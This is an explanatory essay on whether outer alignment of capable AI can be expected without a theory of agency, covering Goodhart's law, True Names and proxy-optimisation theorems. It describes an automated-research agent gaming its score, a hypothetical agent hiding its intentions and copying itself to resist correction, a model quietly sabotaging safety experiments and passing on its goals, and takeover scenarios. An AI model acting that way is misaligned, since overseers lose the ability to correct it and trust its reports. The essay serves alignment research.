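# What evidence could justify expecting outer alignment in highly capable goal-directed AI without a theory of agency

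## The question and the terms it uses

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers tell a system what to aim for through an objective, which can be a score, a reward or an instruction. Outer alignment means that a system pursuing this objective well would bring about what its designers want. If the system is weak, developers can watch what happens and change the objective, but if it could outplan them, they would need some reason to expect outer alignment beforehand. Researchers disagree about what could count as such a reason and whether it would have to come from a theory of what agents and goals are.

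Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three aims covered by the word "alignment": reliability at the tasks users set, avoidance of harmful social trends, and avoidance of takeover by systems that optimise for the wrong thing. Progress on one aim can set back another. For example, a model that makes fewer factual errors is more reliable, but also more dangerous if its goals are bad. Outer alignment of very capable systems falls mainly under avoiding takeover. A system can be outer aligned whether or not its designers want anything good.

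### A research agent and its panel

Suppose a laboratory has a capable research agent, a language model that can read papers, write code and run experiments. The laboratory asks the agent for a method of aligning AI systems stronger than the agent itself. Nobody knows the right answer, so specialists read each proposal and score it by how strongly they approve of it. Training then adjusts the agent so that its proposals score higher.

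The laboratory wants a method that works, but the score measures the panel's approval, which is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that goal. Suppose some proposals contain errors too subtle for the panel to notice, and a few of these are more persuasive than any sound proposal, since a sound proposal has to state its gaps. An agent that maximized approval would then submit a flawed method. This would be a failure of outer alignment, because the agent would be faithfully pursuing the wrong objective.

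Even if the laboratory's panel were perfect, approving a method exactly when it works, the agent might still come out of training with some other goal, such as getting more computing time, and write good proposals only because they bring it computing time. That would be a failure of inner alignment, the property that a trained system's goals match the objective of its training. On any given day, the two agents might submit the same document to the panel.

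The flawed panel illustrates Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. *The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2026) retells the story of a Soviet shoe factory that earned a bonus for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, and so made huge numbers of tiny ones. How badly the proxy fails depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a process searches for options that score well. An agent that drafts two proposals and submits the higher-scoring one will seldom submit an error that fools ten experts, but an agent that chooses from a million drafts might.

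Real research agents already exist for easier versions of the task. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways a weak model could teach a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best a method closed, as a fraction. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to pick that answer without using the weak model at all. Anthropic caught this and disqualified the entry. Anthropic had deliberately chosen a problem with "a single, objective measure of success", which the imaginary panel lacks.

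A later study of research agents, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), likewise limits its conclusions to tasks that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. For tasks that can't be measured this way, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a failure very similar to the panel's, in which the research looks compelling but contains critical errors that neither people nor agents notice, so the developers wrongly believe they have aligned the next system. The paper sets aside deliberate sabotage by the agent and considers errors that can occur without bad intent.

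### Two meanings of outer alignment

Two accounts of outer alignment are in use, both from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who helped introduce the term. Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) defines an objective as outer-aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, is "intent aligned", or roughly, trying to do what we want. This idealisation excludes faults caused by short training or scarce examples, leaving only faults in the objective. Because the condition covers every optimal model, approval fails it if even one possible agent would win the highest approval the panel can give through a persuasive falsehood.

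The definition does not make clear what unlimited data means for an agent whose own choices determine what it experiences. Alex Turner, a critic of the whole scheme, gives the example of someone who likes candy, decides never to see a dentist, and so never collects any data from the dentist's chair. Good intent also does not guarantee good results. A review published under Hubinger's post describes an AI researcher who means well but unwittingly builds a dangerous system. Hubinger's scheme handles such cases with a further property, "capability robustness", which means that the system pursues its goal effectively even in unfamiliar conditions, but the reviewer could not see in what sense the researcher lacked it. This gap matters in practice for the laboratory, because an agent with both outer and inner alignment would sincerely look for a working method and might still get it wrong.

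Five years later, Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) described outer alignment as "the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than you are". He attributes the difficulty to a lack of ground truth, meaning that overseers have no reliable way to find out whether a particular output was good. Developers can fix a fault and try again if a reviewer can read the transcript and see what went wrong, but not if the work is too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch. Hubinger thinks present models have not yet posed this problem. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to solve it by letting weaker judges evaluate the work of stronger systems.

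The 2020 definition describes a fact about an objective, which holds or fails regardless of what anybody knows, while the 2025 gloss describes a problem of evidence, a limit on what people can find out. The evidence problem can occur even when the objective is sound. The panel's approval might be a fine objective at every level of ability, and the laboratory would still have no way to tell. A system's being cleverer than its overseers is not enough to create this problem, because they must also lack an independent check on its work. When a chess program beats every human, for example, nobody doubts that it won, because the rules settle that. The research agent has both problems for the same reason, since the blind spot that leads the panel to reward a flawed method also keeps the panel from discovering that it has done so.

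### The capability threshold

These questions become pressing when an AI system reaches the level of capability needed to solve the alignment problem and to disable the world's AI hardware. A system is at this level if it could do these things, even if nobody asks it to.

The hardware marker comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argued that whoever first built artificial general intelligence would have to use it for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop other developers from building a system that destroys the world. His usual example was to burn all GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run. He offered it as "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" that such an act would take, not as a plan.

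Each marker involves a different difficulty. Devising a method for aligning stronger systems requires long reasoning about machines that do not yet exist, and people have no settled way to check it. Destroying hardware worldwide means acting in an open environment against people who would try to prevent it, so a system with that ability could probably also resist correction. People also dispute whether such work requires a system with goals of its own. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), Gillen and Barnett expect AI capable of novel science to show misaligned, goal-directed behaviour.

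### Goals and the prediction of agents

A goal-directed system chooses actions for their expected outcomes and changes its plan when it meets obstacles. If the laboratory refuses the research agent more computing time, and the agent redesigns its experiments to need less or persuades another team to lend it some, it is behaving in a goal-directed way. Systems can be goal-directed to different degrees.

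People often predict the behaviour of such systems from their goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as having beliefs and aims and expecting it to do whatever serves those aims. This works well on a chess program because everyone knows that the program plays to win. It is harder to apply to a large trained network because less is known about the network's goals. Almost any behaviour is consistent with some goal, so assuming only that a system has goals rules out very little. Prediction therefore requires already knowing which goals are likely.

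A theory of agency would supply that knowledge. It would be a general account of agents, goals, world models and optimisation, precise enough to predict how an agent will behave. Agent foundations is the research programme that seeks such a theory through mathematics and philosophy. Some of its supporters hold that nobody could justifiably expect alignment without one.

Outer alignment concerns the objective, but assessing it still requires knowing something about the agent, because its definition includes the condition "if a system pursued it well". To predict what would happen if a very capable agent pursued the panel's approval, the laboratory has to predict which ways of getting approval the agent would find. The agent may find tricks that are missing from the laboratory's list, even if the laboratory lists every one it can think of.

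### A test for evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. Let R be the hypothesis that the objective is right, W the hypothesis that it is wrong, and E some piece of evidence. Bayes' rule then gives

P(R | E) / P(W | E) = ( P(R) / P(W) ) × ( P(E | R) / P(E | W) )

The left side is the odds on R after seeing the evidence. On the right, the first factor is the odds before seeing it, and the last is the likelihood ratio. A large ratio means the evidence strongly supports R, while a ratio close to one means the evidence should barely change anyone's confidence in R, however impressive it looks.

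A competent agent that pursues the panel's approval will win it whether or not approval is the right objective. The likelihood ratio is therefore about one, so the laboratory can infer from the approval that its agent is competent, but not that the objective is right.

A trial on small models, where the laboratory can check the result, provides better evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent's method would pass such a trial 90% of the time if the objective were right and 80% of the time if it were wrong, because most flaws would show up only in stronger systems. The likelihood ratio is then 9 to 8, so one pass moves even odds to a probability of about 53%. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 would take around forty independent passes. Forty trials by one laboratory on similar small models are far from independent, because they would all miss the flaws that small models don't reveal.

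The confidence needed depends on the stakes. If running a system brings a gain G when the objective is right and a loss L when it is wrong, running it is worthwhile only when the odds on R exceed L divided by G. A loss a thousand times the gain therefore requires odds better than a thousand to one. In ordinary engineering, L is the cost of a repair. Byrnes describes how researchers debug reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards. They train the agent, see what it does, and if it does the wrong thing, turn it off, change the reward and start again. He argues that this routine fails once an agent plans well enough to treat the programmers' intervention as an obstacle. Such an agent could hide its intentions while it gathers resources and copies itself elsewhere. L then includes everything that later attempts would have achieved, and perhaps everyone's life.

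Yudkowsky does not ask for certainty, and says he would accept a system that could carry out a pivotal act with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. This threshold makes more sense if one shares his belief that several other developers would be able to destroy the world within about two years of the first. The acceptable risk depends on what would happen otherwise, so someone who thinks a long pause is possible should ask for much better odds.

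Irreversible failure also limits the evidence developers can gather. They can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but as Yudkowsky points out, they cannot learn from an error that kills them. The most informative test of an objective would be to let a system above the threshold pursue it, but this is the test they most need to avoid if the objective is wrong.

### Turner's objection

Some researchers think the question is badly posed. Alex Turner, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* (2022), argues that dividing alignment into inner and outer replaces one hard problem with two harder ones. He criticizes the strategy of writing an objective that captures what we want very accurately, training the system on it, and getting the system to care about that objective alone.

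Turner objects to the first step because an agent that cares about evaluations of a thing does not care about the thing itself. An agent built to maximise the number of diamonds that a grader expects from its plans will look for plans that fool the grader. The grader must then avoid being fooled by a cleverer agent searching an immense space of plans. Turner was 95% confident that the grader would always have errors the agent could exploit. He adds that nobody has found a safe objective for any real-world task, even one as simple as duplicating one strawberry and then stopping.

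He says training doesn't require one either. He compares the loss function, which scores a network during training, to a chisel, which need not look like the statue it carves. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs first rewards it for lifting its front paws, without wanting lifted paws for their own sake. On this view, what matters is which goals a sequence of rewards produces in the network.

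Turner also appeals to human beings, whose values did not arise from faithfully pursuing the brain's reward signal. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade, for example, is not maximising his reward. Turner guesses that this evidence is worth about one bit, a likelihood ratio of two to one against the split. That seems fair for an argument from a single species whose members share much the same reward circuitry. His case about graders is stronger, and Hubinger has conceded part of the general point. Turner quotes him as saying that the biggest mistake in the terminology was to presume that the way to get an aligned model is to find an aligned loss function and a model that optimises for it. Hubinger now prefers a looser reading, in which the objective need only describe the goal that developers hope the system will acquire. He still expects that in practice developers will have to worry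 about rewards that an agent can fool.

If Turner is right, the laboratory does not need a panel that no agent could deceive. It could train on flawed approval and still produce an agent that cares whether the method works. But it would need a reason to expect that outcome, and Turner identifies controlling how an AI generalises from its training as the field's bottleneck. The same test for evidence applies, but R and W now stand for hypotheses about the agent that training produces. The case for a theory also still applies, but the theory would have to explain how rewards turn into goals, and Turner doubts that anyone will develop a precise one in time.

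The objective still matters to some extent. If the laboratory collects ten thousand proposals and adopts the one the panel likes best, this selection applies optimisation pressure to the panel's judgement, whatever the agent's goals are.

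## The argument that alignment needs exact definitions

The belief that only a theory could justify confidence in an AI system's objective developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have included Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Supporters of this belief have made two arguments, one about what could explain a system's behaviour and the other about what could withstand Goodhart's law.

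### Knowing why a system acts

In 2017 MIRI's researchers disagreed with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, about which kind of AI to study. They wanted to align systems built on principles that people understand the way they understand probability theory, while Christiano wanted to align the messy systems that training produces.

The minimax rule for playing games illustrates the kind of understanding the MIRI side hoped for. A player considers each possible move, assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply, and picks the move whose worst outcome is best. A thoughtful chess player could discover the rule by watching their own thinking. If a program follows it, anyone can explain why the program gave up a knight, because a careful person would have had the same reason. On the MIRI view, people who understood intelligence in general this well could build an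 AI system and explain its actions in the same way, and that explanation would be their ground for expecting it to be aligned. Without that understanding, they would have no such explanation, and it is hard to imagine what other explanation could show that the system was aligned.

MIRI's researchers did not expect ordinary machine learning to supply the understanding they were looking for. For example, someone can train a network to guess which mathematical statements are true and still not know how a reasoner should handle uncertainty about unproved mathematics, because training the network does not show them whatever it has learned about that.

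The "hard to imagine" step is weak, since people often fail to imagine things that turn out to exist. Understanding how a program chooses also doesn't show that it has the right objective. A minimax chess program that counts only captured pieces may win a queen and lose the game, even though its programmers can explain every move. But they can at least find the objective in the code and see what is wrong with it, which nobody can yet do with a large trained network.

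Christiano doubted that intelligence has such a theory. The details of good reasoning may be as untidy as biology, and systems that learn have often beaten systems built on formal accounts of human thought. He preferred to take whatever methods work best and look for either a way to align them or a fundamental obstruction, meaning a good reason why nobody could. One such obstruction is statistical. If the situations a model meets in use are recognisably different from those in its training data, the data alone cannot show whether the model will generalise correctly. A system that has just become able to disable the world's hardware is in a recognisably different situation. Predicting its behaviour from its training record therefore requires a further assumption about how such systems generalise, and the MIRI view is in effect that only a theory could justify that assumption.

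If confidence requires a theory, but reasoning is too messy to have one, then confidence can never be justified. Yudkowsky has come close to this conclusion. In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on theories of agency, described him as someone who hopes to solve alignment on paper. He replied underneath, "I don't think paper solutions will work either", and said that humanity should stop and make people more intelligent before continuing.

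### From proxies to True Names

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who studies abstraction, gave the other defence in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He starts from what he calls the obvious stupid idea, which is to have people label plans or outcomes as good or bad and train an AI to pursue the good ones. His premises are roughly as follows.

1. Human labels are a proxy for what people want.
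2. Proxies fail under heavy optimisation pressure.
3. A powerful AI system will apply heavy optimisation pressure.
4. The failures look fine at first, so developers cannot rely on noticing them in time.
5. Developers who want to be confident beforehand therefore need definitions that keep working under heavy pressure.

Wentworth calls such a definition a "True Name". The argument also applies to inner alignment, since a goal that merely correlated with good labels during training would be a proxy.

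Developers can fix a failed proxy only if they notice the failure. In Wentworth's version of the Soviet factory story, planners paid by the number of nails and got tiny ones, so they switched to paying by weight and got lumps of steel. The planners could see these failures. An AI system trained hard to make the world look good to its overseers could produce what Wentworth calls a "Potemkin village world", which only looks good, and the overseers would see nothing to fix.

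The argument depends mostly on the premise that failures look fine at first, which Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) defends at length. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth describes several ways this process can fail even if AI abilities never jump suddenly. In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the customers' software fails silently. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback has the same effect, because it fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see.

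In another case, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works and publishes the plans. They never think to ask whether the design could be used to make a bomb, and testing the generator as a power source would not prompt the question. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

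People did eventually discover the harm lead was doing, so the historical record supports only the claim that some failures stay hidden for a long time. Wentworth replies that organisations constantly hide problems from themselves, and that the world has survived because it was hard to wipe out the human species with twentieth-century technology.

The premise that proxies fail is a problem for Wentworth's own conclusion. If every proxy failed under pressure, every definition anyone wrote down would fail too, and looking for better ones would be pointless, as many people believe. Wentworth therefore needs at least one formal definition that holds up however hard someone attacks it, and he takes one from information theory.

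### Zero correlation and zero information

Engineers want to build a secure device whose stray radio emissions reveal nothing about the signals inside. They design it so that the emissions have zero correlation with those signals. An adversary then recovers information about the signals with more complicated statistics.

A small case shows how this can happen. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the radio emission be Y = X². The average of X is zero, and since XY = X³, the average of XY is zero as well. The covariance is therefore

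Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X] E[Y] = 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0

and so is the correlation. Yet an eavesdropper who picks up Y = 0 knows for certain that X is 0, and one who picks up Y = 1 knows that it isn't. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Here X fixes Y completely, so the mutual information is simply the entropy of Y, or the average uncertainty about Y before anyone observes it:

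I(X; Y) = H(Y) = −(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

The signal X carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the device leaks more than half of it. The radio raises the eavesdropper's chance of guessing X correctly from one in three to two in three.

Correlation misses the leak because it registers only straight-line relations. The engineers could add a check on the correlation between Y and X², which in this case is perfect, but an adversary facing an improved device would look for some relation that the new check also missed. Zero mutual information leaves nothing to look for. It holds only if P(x, y) = P(x) P(y) for every pair of values, which means that seeing Y never changes the probability of any value of X. Nor can further computing help, because for any way f of processing the emission,

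I(X; f(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y) = 0

The eavesdropper is back to guessing correctly one time in three, no matter how clever they are or how many computers they own.

The two requirements also differ as evidence of security. A laboratory that tested only for correlation would approve both this device and a perfectly secure one, so its approval would have a likelihood ratio of one. A correct proof of zero mutual information could not exist for a device that leaked by radio. The remaining uncertainty is whether the mathematics describes the actual device. The engineers may have the wrong model of the transmitter, or the device may leak through its power cable, which a theorem about radio does not cover. An exact definition makes the adversary's intelligence irrelevant, so the engineers only need to check by ordinary investigation whether the definition's conditions hold.

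### From a definition of values to a theory of agency

Suppose the laboratory from the earlier example wants to replace its panel's approval with something as dependable as mutual information. Wentworth lists several concepts that might serve. The most direct would be an exact definition of human values, "insofar as such a thing exists". Another could be an exact account of "do what I mean" or of corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction. A 'pointer' to human values could also serve, meaning a procedure that would pick them out without anyone having to write them down. Wentworth compares this to an efficient market, which determines what makes a nail valuable although no planner has defined it.

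To point an AI at a person's values, the laboratory would have to say which facts about the person are those values. It might define them as the outcomes the person steers towards, but then it needs a definition of goals. Only things that optimise have goals, so it also has to say which physical processes count as optimising. A marble settles at the bottom of a bowl wherever in the bowl it starts, and a good definition must either exclude the marble or explain why it counts. Saying that a process steered the world towards an outcome means comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened, so the laboratory also needs an account of counterfactuals.

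People's goals are also about friends, forests and fair treatment, which appear in a person's model of the world but not in a list of particles. An AI system with a very different model would have to find the same things in its own model. The laboratory therefore needs a theory of world models and of abstraction, which is how many small physical details make up a large object such as a forest. Finally, people and AI systems are part of the world they model, whereas textbooks usually treat decision-makers as separate from it. Researchers call this the problem of embeddedness.

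These steps turn a request for a better objective into a request for a theory of agency. The theory would also help with inner alignment, because developers with exact definitions of optimisers and goals could search a trained network for an optimiser and check what goal it was pursuing.

Wentworth suggests that researchers might recognise a True Name when the same definition emerges from many different instances of a concept, and when they can show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. The definition of computation passed a test of this kind. Altair (2025) points out in *Agent foundations* that once people had a useful definition of computation, they could settle important questions about computers without checking them against reality.

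Mutual information and computation are encouraging examples, but Wentworth and Altair chose them because they worked, and neither is about what anybody wants. The definition of computation lets people prove that no program can solve certain problems, but it doesn't let them tell whether a payroll program pays the right people. A theory of agency might also be correct but too general to be much use. For instance, people can infer little about an animal from the general idea of evolution by selection until they add the particular circumstances of life on Earth. Agent foundations has results about several of the concepts on Wentworth's list, but nobody has an exact definition of human values.

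### Success without a theory

Wentworth concedes that people sometimes get things right without a True Name. Markets and reputations solved the problem of bad nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either, and users of the one-time pad, a method of encryption, could see that it was secure before anyone could prove it. He allows that AI alignment could also succeed without a True Name, and in *Alignment By Default* (2020) he estimated the chance of this at about 10% if deep learning continued on its course. He objects that people who succeeded by accident would not know it. People have also failed by accident with both markets and encryption, repeatedly and sometimes disastrously.

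Wentworth claims that people without a theory would be unable to tell success from failure until it was too late, not that alignment is impossible without one. His two examples don't entirely fit even this narrower claim, because carpenters and cipher clerks were confident with good reason. A carpenter can hammer in a nail and see whether it holds. With the one-time pad, the sender adds a random key bit to each bit of the message, ignoring carries, and uses each key once. Any message of the right length could have produced the coded text under some key, and every key is equally likely, so the coded text gives no reason to favor one message over another. Someone who understands this has in effect proved the cipher secure without using formal notation.

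An easy, reliable check justified confidence in one case, and an argument that covered every possible attack justified it in the other. The laboratory has no easy check, since nobody can safely try out an alignment method on a system above the capability threshold. It could still hope for an informal argument as good as the clerk's, but people who rely on informal arguments often misjudge which parts of a design matter. For example, a clerk may think it harmless to use one key for two messages, but anyone who adds the two coded texts together cancels the key and gets the sum of the two messages.

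A commenter on Wentworth's post questioned the choice he offers between lucky success and exact definitions. The commenter argued that the need for theory depends on how sharply the pressure towards misbehaviour grows as systems become more capable, which is unknown. On this view, alignment happens by default if the pressure doesn't grow. If it grows moderately, improved versions of present methods, such as closer oversight and better detection of bad behaviour, will be enough. Developers need True Names only if it grows without limit.

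This correction is fair, because the premise that proxies fail under pressure doesn't specify how much pressure it takes or how badly they fail. Developers can measure misbehaviour in their current systems, but pressure that grows slowly throughout would give the same measurements as pressure that stays low and then rises sharply near the threshold, until that rise began. Extrapolating beyond these measurements therefore requires an assumption about how capability produces misbehaviour. The assumption need not be an exact theory of agency, but it has to be based on something other than the measurements.

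### The first high-stakes attempt

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares makes a related claim without asking for exact definitions. He argues that at least some part of an AI system's design will have to rest on a theory of cognition, and that the theory will have to work on the first high-stakes attempt in the real world.

He compares the situation to choosing a dictator. A country considering giving Bob absolute power might first make him mock dictator of a town and watch how he behaves. But Bob knows that his neighbours can still beat him up or refuse him the job. Deciding whether to abuse pretend power while they watch is different from deciding whether to order the army into parliament, so his good conduct in the town is weak evidence of how he would use real power. Developers can do better than the country because they can inspect an AI system's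 internal states and give it convincing simulations of power. However, they need a theory of how the system thinks to know that a simulation puts it in the same state as the real opportunity would.

A Bob who means to seize power and a Bob who doesn't would both behave well in the town, so good behavior there is little evidence about which one he is. The developers could use a theory of Bob's mind to find an observation that distinguishes the two. This could be a rough empirical theory, built by studying the internals of neural networks, as long as its predictions about this one transition were correct. It would not have to hold under unlimited optimization pressure, as a True Name would.

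Soares doesn't think a theory would be enough, since most theories fail somewhere when people first use them under new conditions. Newton's mechanics predicted well for two centuries, and the only signs of error were small anomalies such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Engineers who relied on it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss, but they would succeed in putting a satellite into orbit. Soares therefore recommends giving the first powerful systems the least demanding task that would help. His analogy also weakens the case for theory somewhat, because a theory can be well tested, widely believed and wrong in the conditions that matter.

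Kosoy does not object to experiments but thinks theory should come first, because researchers need it to interpret their results and extend them to new cases. Kosoy also borrows Yudkowsky's point that if rocket designers overlook something important, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to be unexpectedly efficient. Ignorance about AI systems should therefore lower the starting odds that an objective is right, and researchers then need stronger evidence to conclude that it is.

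People often use "first critical try" to mean different things. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties it to the first moment at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. One system might be able to do this alone, or several might do it by coordinating or by seeking power at around the same time without coordinating. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single system is ever in that position, but finds it harder to see how they could rule out the other cases. People who rely on some AI systems to restrain others lose that protection if the restraining systems also seek power.

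Carlsmith also observes that a critical attempt isn't alarming in itself. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical attempt with respect to poison, since they couldn't learn from a fatal sip, but they have excellent reason to expect to survive. Complex engineering sometimes works the first time too. The moon landing did because engineers had learned enough from similar, safer trials. Whether people must succeed at the first critical try is therefore a separate question from whether they can prepare for it by studying safer cases.

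In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that people have to get the critical attempt right, but rejects the idea that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. For example, researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study how an AI might deceive its overseers before any AI can do so dangerously. He worries that companies will be able to sell useful AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to do this work in time.

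Christiano accepts much of what Wentworth says about proxies. He thinks there is probably no reward function usable in training that people would be happy for an arbitrarily intelligent system to optimise as hard as possible. He hopes for a reward that improves along with the system, so that the judge is always good enough for the agent it is judging. If that worked, no proxy would have to withstand unlimited optimisation pressure. Developers could then do without a True Name, though they would need a reason to believe that the judge was keeping up with the agent.

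### Gradual progress and repeated failure

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, goes further than Christiano. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), he predicts that each generation of aligned models will help supervise the next, and he bases much of his case on how well current models behave. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his reply to the worry that alignment must succeed on the first attempt: "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that new models are expensive, that they improve slowly during training, and that progress from one to the next has been smooth. He concludes that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, so engineers can learn from a misaligned model as they learn from a collapsed bridge.

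Transformer quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, making a similar argument that developers can adapt their safeguards step by step as the models improve. But he does not share the conclusion. He says alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Garriga-Alonso later corrected a remark about insider trading in his post, calling it naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post".

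Whether the steps are small also depends on how we measure them. Recent progress looks linear on ratings based on how often one model beats another, but exponential, with each step larger than the last, when measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. To settle the question, we would need to know which measure tracks the difficulty of supervising a stronger system with a weaker one, which nobody has established.

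People learn from repeated failure only if they survive the failures and notice them, as they do when a bridge falls. Gradual progress is a good reason to expect people to survive an early failure, since a model only slightly ahead of its rivals probably can't overpower everyone. It is a much weaker reason to expect them to notice one. A misaligned model that helps design its successor could quietly sabotage some safety experiments, pass on its own goals and leave seizing power to a more capable system. From outside, each step would look like the smooth progress that Garriga-Alonso describes.

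How well people notice such things is partly an empirical question, and better monitoring could help them notice more without any theory of agency. Christiano has long expected researchers to learn from experiments, but he is not confident that they will learn enough. According to the summary of his November 2026 interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The same month, he opened a lecture in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

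## Theorems on maximising an incomplete objective

Several theorems make Wentworth's premise about proxies more precise for simplified worlds by specifying when maximising a proxy does harm and how much. Their proofs don't require a theory of agency, because each theorem assumes that the agent maximises a given score.

### Attributes and limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy objective includes only some of them. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one per attribute. The person's utility U is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. A cost C also rises whenever any attribute rises, and a state is feasible only if its cost is at most zero, so the attributes cannot all grow without limit. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot changes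 the world step by step until its proxy score reaches the highest feasible value, or grows without limit if there is no highest value. The person knows nothing else about how the robot will behave.

If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise the proxy score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. The state would then not be final.

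The person may not mind, so to prove serious harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. It holds if, for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. The main theorem is that, given compactness, for any level of utility, however low, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually takes the person's utility to that level or below if the floor of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. Conversely, without compactness, a robot could maximise some incomplete proxy without this guaranteed harm.

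Diminishing returns tend to produce compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in utility U from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the resulting increase in C. Compactness holds if every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, given some technical conditions on U and C.

The result is illustrated with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because these are the easiest to measure. In the simulation, total utility rises, levels off and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. The same happens when the proxy contains any other pair of attributes.

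### A two-attribute example

In a smaller example, true utility is ln a + ln b, resources limit a + b to at most 2, and the proxy counts only a. The best feasible state is (1, 1), where utility is 0. The world starts at (0.5, 0.5), with half its resources unused.

| Stage | a (the proxy) | b | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.39 |
| Spare resources used up | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
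| Most of b drained | 1.9 | 0.1 | −1.66 |

At first the robot can raise a without touching b, and the person benefits. Once the spare resources run out, it can raise a only by taking from b, and utility starts to fall. The person remains better off than at the start until a passes about 1.87, which is 91% of the way through the proxy's rise from 0.5 to 2. Utility then keeps falling without limit as b approaches zero.

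Early improvement is therefore poor evidence about the end state. A robot with the correct objective would also begin by using the spare resources, so observing only that life is getting better gives a likelihood ratio close to one. Measuring b would help, since a robot with the correct objective would raise it, but designers often leave an attribute out because they can't measure it.

The research agent could go through the same stages. Suppose the panel rewards clear writing and cannot see hidden errors. While the agent has time to spare, it can write more clearly without neglecting its checks, but when time runs short, it can gain approval by cutting them.

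### Floors and balance

The example fits the theorem if we measure the attributes as x = ln a and y = ln b, so that utility is x + y and the limit on resources is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. Compactness then holds. But if b physically cannot fall below 0.2, the robot will finish at (1.8, 0.2), where utility is −1.02, still better than the start. The robot does net harm only if the floor of b is below about 0.13.

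This is one of two objections to compactness in Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*. One is that the condition is too weak, because it shows only that maximising a proxy would be harmful if the floors were low, and they may not be. The other is that it is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. For example, 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) ranks all states in the same order as x + y but always lies between 0 and 1. Replacing x + y with this function changes neither what the robot does nor the person's preferences between outcomes, yet compactness no longer holds.

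Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. A robot that pushes every unmentioned attribute to its floor then misses the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then leads to a worse outcome than doing nothing. The example satisfies both conditions if the floor for b is 0.1, but only Minimal Balance if it is 0.2.

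Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we know that the robot will drive the unmentioned attributes to their floors, the condition adds only that this would be worse than the present. But people can often judge whether it holds. No quantity of other goods would make up for having no breathable air, so an objective that omits air satisfies Actual Balance if the agent can remove the air. A weak agent can't push an attribute very far down, even when doing so would raise its score. As agents become more capable, the floors that protected people from earlier ones may disappear.

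Neth also points out that these results concern the long run and give no rate at which things go wrong. Estimating that rate would require assumptions about the path the agent takes.

### Changing the objective in time

The theorem applies to a proxy that nobody revises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if the robot keeps constant every attribute the proxy omits, because then any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, this robot would stop at (1.5, 0.5). However, it is difficult to make a robot leave many attributes unchanged when nobody has listed them.

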